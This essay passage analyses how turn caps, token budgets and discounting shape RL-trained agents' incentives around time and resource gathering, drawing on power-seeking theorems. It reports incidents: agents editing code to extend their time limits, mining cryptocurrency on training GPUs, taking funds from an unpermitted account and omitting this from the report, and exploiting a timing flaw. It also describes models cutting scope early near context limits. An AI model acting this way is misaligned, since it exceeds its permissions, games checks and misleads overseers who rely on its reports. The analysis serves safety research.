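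Anthropic offers a similar feature for some Claude models. *Task budgets* describes a countdown that covers a whole task, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Each piece of text counts once, even though the developer's program resends the history with every request. In Anthropic's example, three turns use 19,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget, leaving 81,000. If the developer also subtracts the resent text, the countdown drops too fast and the model finishes earlier than it needs to. If the program summarizes the history, the developer has to pass on the remaining amount, or the countdown restarts from the full total.

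The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to complete an action. Anthropic warns that a budget that is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, can lead the model to refuse the task, cut its scope sharply or stop early. In Pardo and colleagues' grid world, the agent that could see the clock also learned to stay put when it couldn't reach a goal in time, which was the best choice because each move lost it a point. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no penalty for overrunning, a language model would gain nothing by refusing, so training on the reward alone wouldn't teach it to refuse. Anthropic doesn't explain what causes its model's behavior.

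### Estimating how much the work will take

A countdown shows how much budget remains, but to decide whether a setup step will fit, the agent also has to estimate how much the rest of the work will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models make this estimate, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant. The researchers recorded each model doing a task without a budget, then replayed the recording up to each turn with a summary of the budget used so far. At each point, they asked the same model to give a range for how much more it would need or to say that it couldn't finish. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, web-style research questions, software repairs and warehouse management.

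In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On software repairs, the models' estimated range contained the true cost least often for Qwen3 235B (6.5% of the time) and most often for GPT-5.2 Instant (44.3%). Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most repairs (71.9%), but its range contained the true cost only 30.3% of the time. Across all the tasks, success and the quality of the estimates were only weakly correlated (about 0.35).

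An agent that underestimates the work can start preparations that lower its expected reward. Suppose the cap is 55 turns and the agent estimates that the work in the earlier example takes 16 to 48 turns, a fifth less than it really does. It will calculate that the ten-turn setup raises its expected reward from 0.60 to 0.73, when the setup actually lowers it from 0.53 to 0.50. So an agent that can see its cap may still use its turns badly, though the loss in this example is small.

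The models were also slow to flag failing attempts. In attempts that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and typically rated it as infeasible only in the last fifth. Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping whenever a model rated a task as infeasible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

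Training improved the yes-or-no judgment much more than the range. After supervised training, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further reinforcement learning, its ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Undiscounted training with an ordinary success reward encourages accurate estimates only indirectly, when they change a decision that affects the outcome.

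### Hurrying near the context limit

Some models have finished too early because they expected to run out of room. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this behavior in its coding agent, Devin. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it summarized its progress, took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise. Cognition added reminders at both the start and end of the prompt because reminders at the start alone weren't enough.

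Cognition also tried switching on a version of the model with a million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. At 180,000 tokens, a model with a 200,000-token window has 20,000 left, while one with a million-token window appears to have 820,000. The hurrying therefore seems to have depended on the limit the model expected, not just on how much text it had already produced. Cognition doesn't report how often the model hurried or how many more tasks it completed after the change.

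According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, Sonnet 4.5 receives its total token budget at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call. Anthropic says it trained the model to use this information to persist "until the very end". Cognition saw the opposite behavior, and doesn't explain why the model's estimates were wrong when the interface was supplying an exact count.

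Anthropic's engineers also ran into the problem. In a post about building whole applications with agents, Anthropic reports that summarizing the history wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, and the engineers had to end the session and start a new agent with an empty window and a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", so they dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, describing the behavior as gone in Opus 4.5, which made the resets "dead weight".

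These posts don't show whether different training fixed the problem. The current edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* lists Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as receiving the automatic countdown. Opus 4.5 isn't on the list, so it may simply have lacked the countdown that triggers the problem. Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't receive the countdown either, although developers can set a task budget for them.

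Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that this later model still shows the habit in rare cases. In very long sessions, it sometimes suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over the work or trims what it was going to do. This happens most often when the harness shows the model how many tokens remain. Anthropic advises developers to avoid showing the count where possible, or to add a message telling the model it has ample room left.

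That advice is compatible with Pardo and colleagues' recommendation to show the agent how much time remains, because the two concern different kinds of limit. Suppose an agent has 20,000 tokens left in its window. A patch it could submit now has a 40% chance of passing, and another 30,000 tokens of work would raise that to 80%. If the attempt ends when the window fills, the agent should submit now. If the harness will summarize the history and let it continue, it should keep working, since submitting now would lower its chance of passing by up to 40 percentage points. In the second case, the countdown tracks a limit that doesn't end the task, so finishing early is like Hopper's photo finish in a simulation that keeps running.

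Undiscounted training with a visible hard limit would reward this kind of hurrying, so a training limit is a plausible cause, but neither Cognition nor Anthropic reports an experiment linking the two. Sonnet 4.5 could also have learned the behavior from examples of sessions that end in a summary, or from the wording of the budget messages. A developer could test these explanations by training two copies of a model with the same countdown, ending rollouts at the limit for one copy and summarizing and continuing for the other. Both copies would then do the same tasks with the same history and a displayed total of either 200,000 or a million tokens. If only the first copy hurried when shown the smaller total, the training limit would be the likely cause.

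## Do limits discourage gathering resources, or make extra time worth having?

The setup steps so far have been small, such as a test, a script or a search through a project's history. Some researchers worry that an agent trained on long tasks might also learn to seek more computing power, wider network access and protection against being switched off, whatever its goal, because these would help with almost any task. Philosophers call this idea the instrumental convergence thesis, and the usual statement of it comes from a 2012 paper by Nick Bostrom.

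Such preparations help only later, so the argument depends on how much the agent loses by waiting. An agent that discounts heavily places little value on a server it will need 500 turns from now, while an undiscounted agent values it fully if the rollout lasts that long.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. They consider an environment with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent always knows the current state, and they leave the reward open. The power of a state s is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

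POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V* is the highest discounted return the agent can get from s under R, and E averages over reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave, such as being shut down, has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of the two.

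To compare actions across reward functions, Turner and colleagues then take a reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if at least as many of these versions support it as contradict it. A tie is therefore enough, though they also give conditions that rule out ties.

Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every γ from 0 to 1. If one action leads to copies of all the futures that another leads to, with the states relabeled, and perhaps to other futures too, then most reward functions favor the action with more options. But the copies must match the originals step for step. A detour to fetch a resource delays everything after it, so these results usually don't cover it. Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy.

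The results that apply more widely are for γ = 1, defined as maximizing average reward over an endless future. Delay then doesn't lower the average, so only where the agent ends up matters. Under most reward functions, the best policy is to head for the larger set of places the agent could end up, and therefore to avoid shutdown, which is a single such place with no way out.

For γ slightly below 1, they prove only that an action that strictly seeks power at γ = 1 still does so. They leave to future work whether that action is still optimal for most reward functions. The claim that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources is a conjecture. Even at γ = 1, seeking power isn't always optimal. In one of their small examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

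If a checker scores the final result once, we can treat a 60-turn rollout as endless by imagining that the agent stays in its final state forever and collects that score at every step. Its average reward then equals the score, so undiscounted training without a limit fits the γ = 1 case. A turn cap changes the problem because the agent can reach only the final states that fit within its remaining turns.

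### A detour to more options

Suppose an agent can choose immediately among three outcomes, or spend five extra turns getting access to a system that offers ten others. The 13 rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Without a discount or a cap, the detour is optimal for 10/13 of reward functions. A discount factor of γ per turn multiplies that share by γ^15.

| Time cost | Share of reward functions that favor the detour |
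|---|---|
| No discount, no cap | 77% |
| γ = 0.99 per turn | 66% |
| γ = 0.972 | 50% |
| γ = 0.95 | 36% |
| Cap with room for the detour | 77% |
| Cap too tight for the detour | 0% |

A cap has no effect on the detour until it makes the detour impossible, while a discount gradually makes the detour less appealing. Variation in how long the work takes would make the cap's effect gradual too.

A discount also changes which resources are worth having. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents may tend to accumulate power that is useful in the short term when γ is near 0 and in the long term when γ is near 1. A heavily discounted agent may still seek whatever gives it the most choices on its next move.

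Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions aren't random, since developers choose them for a purpose. They also caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely see the whole state of their environment. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that proving power helps with most goals would not be enough to predict catastrophe. One would also have to show that agents will pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank because he also cares about fairness and other people.

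The theorems compare one action with another and don't measure how much harm an agent would accept to gain power, so I think Thorstad's objection to the strong conclusion holds. The objection matters less for training limits, where the question is only whether an update makes resource gathering slightly more or less likely.

### Which payoffs training counts

A resource can raise the training reward only if it helps the agent before the rollout ends, whether the trainer uses a cap or a discount. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a training system for agents that operate a computer. The system resets each virtual machine to a clean copy when an attempt finishes or runs out of steps, so a program or password that the agent saved there is gone by the next attempt.

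Turn caps and discounting still differ in how much they penalize the turns spent gathering resources. Suppose a model already tends to spend three turns securing lasting access that it doesn't need for the task. If a rollout ends 30 turns before its cap, those turns don't reduce its reward, so the reward doesn't discourage the habit. Under the 40-turn cap in the earlier example, where the work takes 21 to 60 turns, they eliminate 15% of the successes. With discounting at γ = 0.972, they reduce the reward of every success by 8%.

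Reinforcement learning can also produce a strategy that relies on a resource when the reward doesn't penalize using it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells how a controller trained to keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists would never have used the coils that way, but the reward included no penalty for the strain. The researchers removed the controller's access to the coils and retrained it.

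### Investing early and harvesting late

When an agent collects reward throughout a task, a deadline affects when it prepares. Economists use turnpike theorems to describe the pattern, in which the agent soon gets onto an efficient route, stays on it for most of the task and leaves it near the end. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) explains that the name comes from the best path's resemblance to a highway with entrance and exit ramps.

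Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives two versions of the turnpike result for Markov decision processes, the kind of environment that Turner and colleagues also use. In the version with a discount, there is a number K such that, until the last K steps, the best actions would also be best with no deadline.

Without a discount, the theorem also requires that, as the available time grows, one more step adds nearly the same reward whatever state the agent starts in. The best early decisions then maximize long-run average reward. The condition can fail if the task runs in a strict cycle, and the best early move may then depend on whether the number of turns is odd or even. With or without a discount, the theorem determines the early decisions completely only if a single decision is best in the long run.

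For example, suppose an agent earns a point for every record it processes. It can process one per turn by hand, or spend ten turns writing a script that processes three per turn. After each turn of use, there is a 1% chance that the record format changes and breaks the script. An agent without a working script should write one if it has at least 16 turns left and otherwise work by hand. An agent with 60 turns and an agent with 600 therefore follow the same rule until the last 15 turns. In the long run, each extra turn adds about 2.7 points, whether or not the agent starts with a script. With a discount factor γ below about 0.9, the agent would never write the script, however many turns it had.

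A deadline gives limited reassurance about resource gathering, because the agent invests only in what it can use before then. But in a long task, the deadline doesn't affect most decisions.

The undiscounted theorem holds trivially for a rollout with a single score at the end. The reward per step is zero until then, so every decision has the same long-run average reward and counts as optimal. The pattern is more relevant to rollouts that earn reward along the way, such as the AppWorld runs that rewarded progress or the prompts that put three problems under one token limit.

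### The value of a longer limit

The same formula that gives the price of a delay also gives the value of extra time. If k more turns were available, the expected reward would rise by

p · [F(T+k) − F(T)]

where F(t) is again the probability that the work takes t turns or fewer. Extra time is valuable where attempts are running out of it. Under a 40-turn cap in the earlier example, ten more turns raise the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.45.

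The formula understates the value of time if the agent would use the extra turns to prepare. The table shows the best expected reward when the agent can choose whether to do the ten-turn setup that raises its success rate from 60% to 80%.

| Turn cap | Best expected reward | With ten more turns | Value of ten more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
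| 65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Ten more turns are worth the most at a cap of 60. An agent that starts work at once never runs out of time at that cap, but the extra turns would give it time for the setup. Even if getting them took one turn, the agent would gain 0.18. An agent can therefore benefit from more time even when its truncation rate is zero.

Harsher penalties for overruns increase both the value of extra time and the loss from delay. If an overrun scores −1 and a wrong answer scores 0, ten more turns under the 40-turn cap are worth 0.40 instead of 0.15 to an agent that starts work at once.

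Whether a limit gives an agent an incentive to interfere with it depends on where the limit is enforced. The agent may be unable to change a token limit on the developer's own servers, but it could change a timeout written in a file it can edit. In a training run, the trainer applies the discount after the rollout has ended, so an agent can finish sooner but can't change the rate. A real chance of interruption is mathematically the same as a discount, but an agent facing one would gain by preventing the interruption.

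Some designs let agents get more time within the rules. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system of research agents in which the coding agent can adjust the timeout on its own programs, up to a fixed ceiling, so it can run a slow statistical model. Time above the ceiling may still be valuable, but the agent has no permitted way to get it.

A limit on one resource can also increase the value of others. The token budgets that Lamb and colleagues used counted every token the agent wrote but not the environment's replies. An agent short of tokens gains from anything that lets it do the work with fewer counted tokens, such as a script or a second agent whose output doesn't count. The pressure to save tokens could therefore encourage an agent to gather computing power.

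### What agents have done about limits

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that wrote and ran machine-learning experiments and then wrote papers about them. When an experiment exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The researchers had put few restrictions on the code it could run, and they recommended strict isolation for later systems.

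Extending the limit is a quick way to get a result, so the behavior fits the calculation above. But the system used general models that other companies had already trained, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers observed what these models did under a time limit, but didn't test whether earlier training under limits had taught them to do it.

There is better evidence that longer limits would help some agents. *Agent in a Bottle* (October 2026) gave agents a budget for turning their abilities into cheap, reusable programs. The researchers then reran the attempts that had run out of budget, this time without the cut-off. Some agents improved substantially, but for most of them the shortfall had causes other than the budget. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the agents would have tried to obtain extra time.

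In other incidents, agents took resources during training, but the accounts don't link this to time limits. Researchers at Alibaba trained an agent called ROME with the tools described in *Let It Flow* (2025), including isolated environments for it to act in. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the company's firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The agent had diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, which its task didn't require. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the researchers, who attribute the behavior to "autonomous tool use under RL optimization".

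If mining didn't help with the task, neither what is lost by using a step nor the value of extra time explains why it began. A loose limit might explain why training didn't remove it, but to tell, we would need to know how close the rollouts came to their limits.

Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a more direct case of gathering a resource for a task. During training, an internal OpenAI model needed test currency, which has no real-world value, and couldn't get it through the usual channels. It took some from an account it had no permission to use, completed the task and left the source of the funds out of its final report. Because the currency helped the model complete the task within the same rollout, the reward could reinforce taking it.

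The model had considered whether using the funds was ethical and then rationalized using them. Thorstad argues that language models understand moral limits, citing GPT-4o's refusal, in conversation, to harm people for a cancer cure. The OpenAI case shows that a model can recognize a moral question and still take the resource, though the harm was far smaller than the kind Thorstad was discussing.

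Training can also teach a model to cheat when speed is part of the reward. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to write faster GPU programs. In an early version, 82 of 250 programs exploited a flaw in the timing method that made them look faster. This is evidence about what training taught the model, but the pressure came from rewarding fast programs, not from limiting the rollout.

None of these projects compared models trained under different limits, so they don't show whether training under a binding limit teaches a model to seek more time. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model under a slack cap and another under a binding cap, both in isolated environments, then giving both copies the same tasks with a stated limit and a permitted way to request an extension. They would count the requests and any attempts to change the limit without permission. If only the copy trained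 under the binding cap made more unauthorized attempts than the original model, the binding cap would be the likely cause.

### Slack limits and skipped checks

One reply to the worry about time-seeking is that limits in real training are often slack. The mathematics runs that Ayoub and colleagues compared had limits at least three times the average answer length. If most rollouts end well before the limit, extra time is worth little and the model has little to learn about getting more of it. But a slack limit doesn't discourage other kinds of resource gathering either, so the original concern about gathering resources remains. Limits can also begin to bind during training, as the reasoning stage of Rufus-Air showed.

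Tightening the limit to discourage resource gathering can also discourage useful actions, because a turn counts the same whatever the agent uses it for. Running a test, rereading an instruction and asking a user for permission all take time. The agents that Tang, Tao and colleagues trained with fixed tools came to run fewer tests on their own repairs, although a limit is only one possible explanation.

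A turn limit is most likely to discourage steps whose benefits the checker doesn't measure. Under the 60-turn cap in the earlier example, one extra turn lowers the expected reward by 1.5 points. Asking permission before using someone's account takes a turn and adds nothing to the score, so training discourages it. Using the account without asking also takes one turn, but if it raises the success rate from 60% to 65%, the expected reward rises by 3.4 points. An extra turn lowers the expected reward by the same 1.5 points at any cap from 21 to 60 turns, so a tighter cap in that range would discourage asking permission just as much. Using the account would help less under a tighter cap, because fewer attempts would finish in time, but it would still raise the expected reward until the cap fell to 33 turns.
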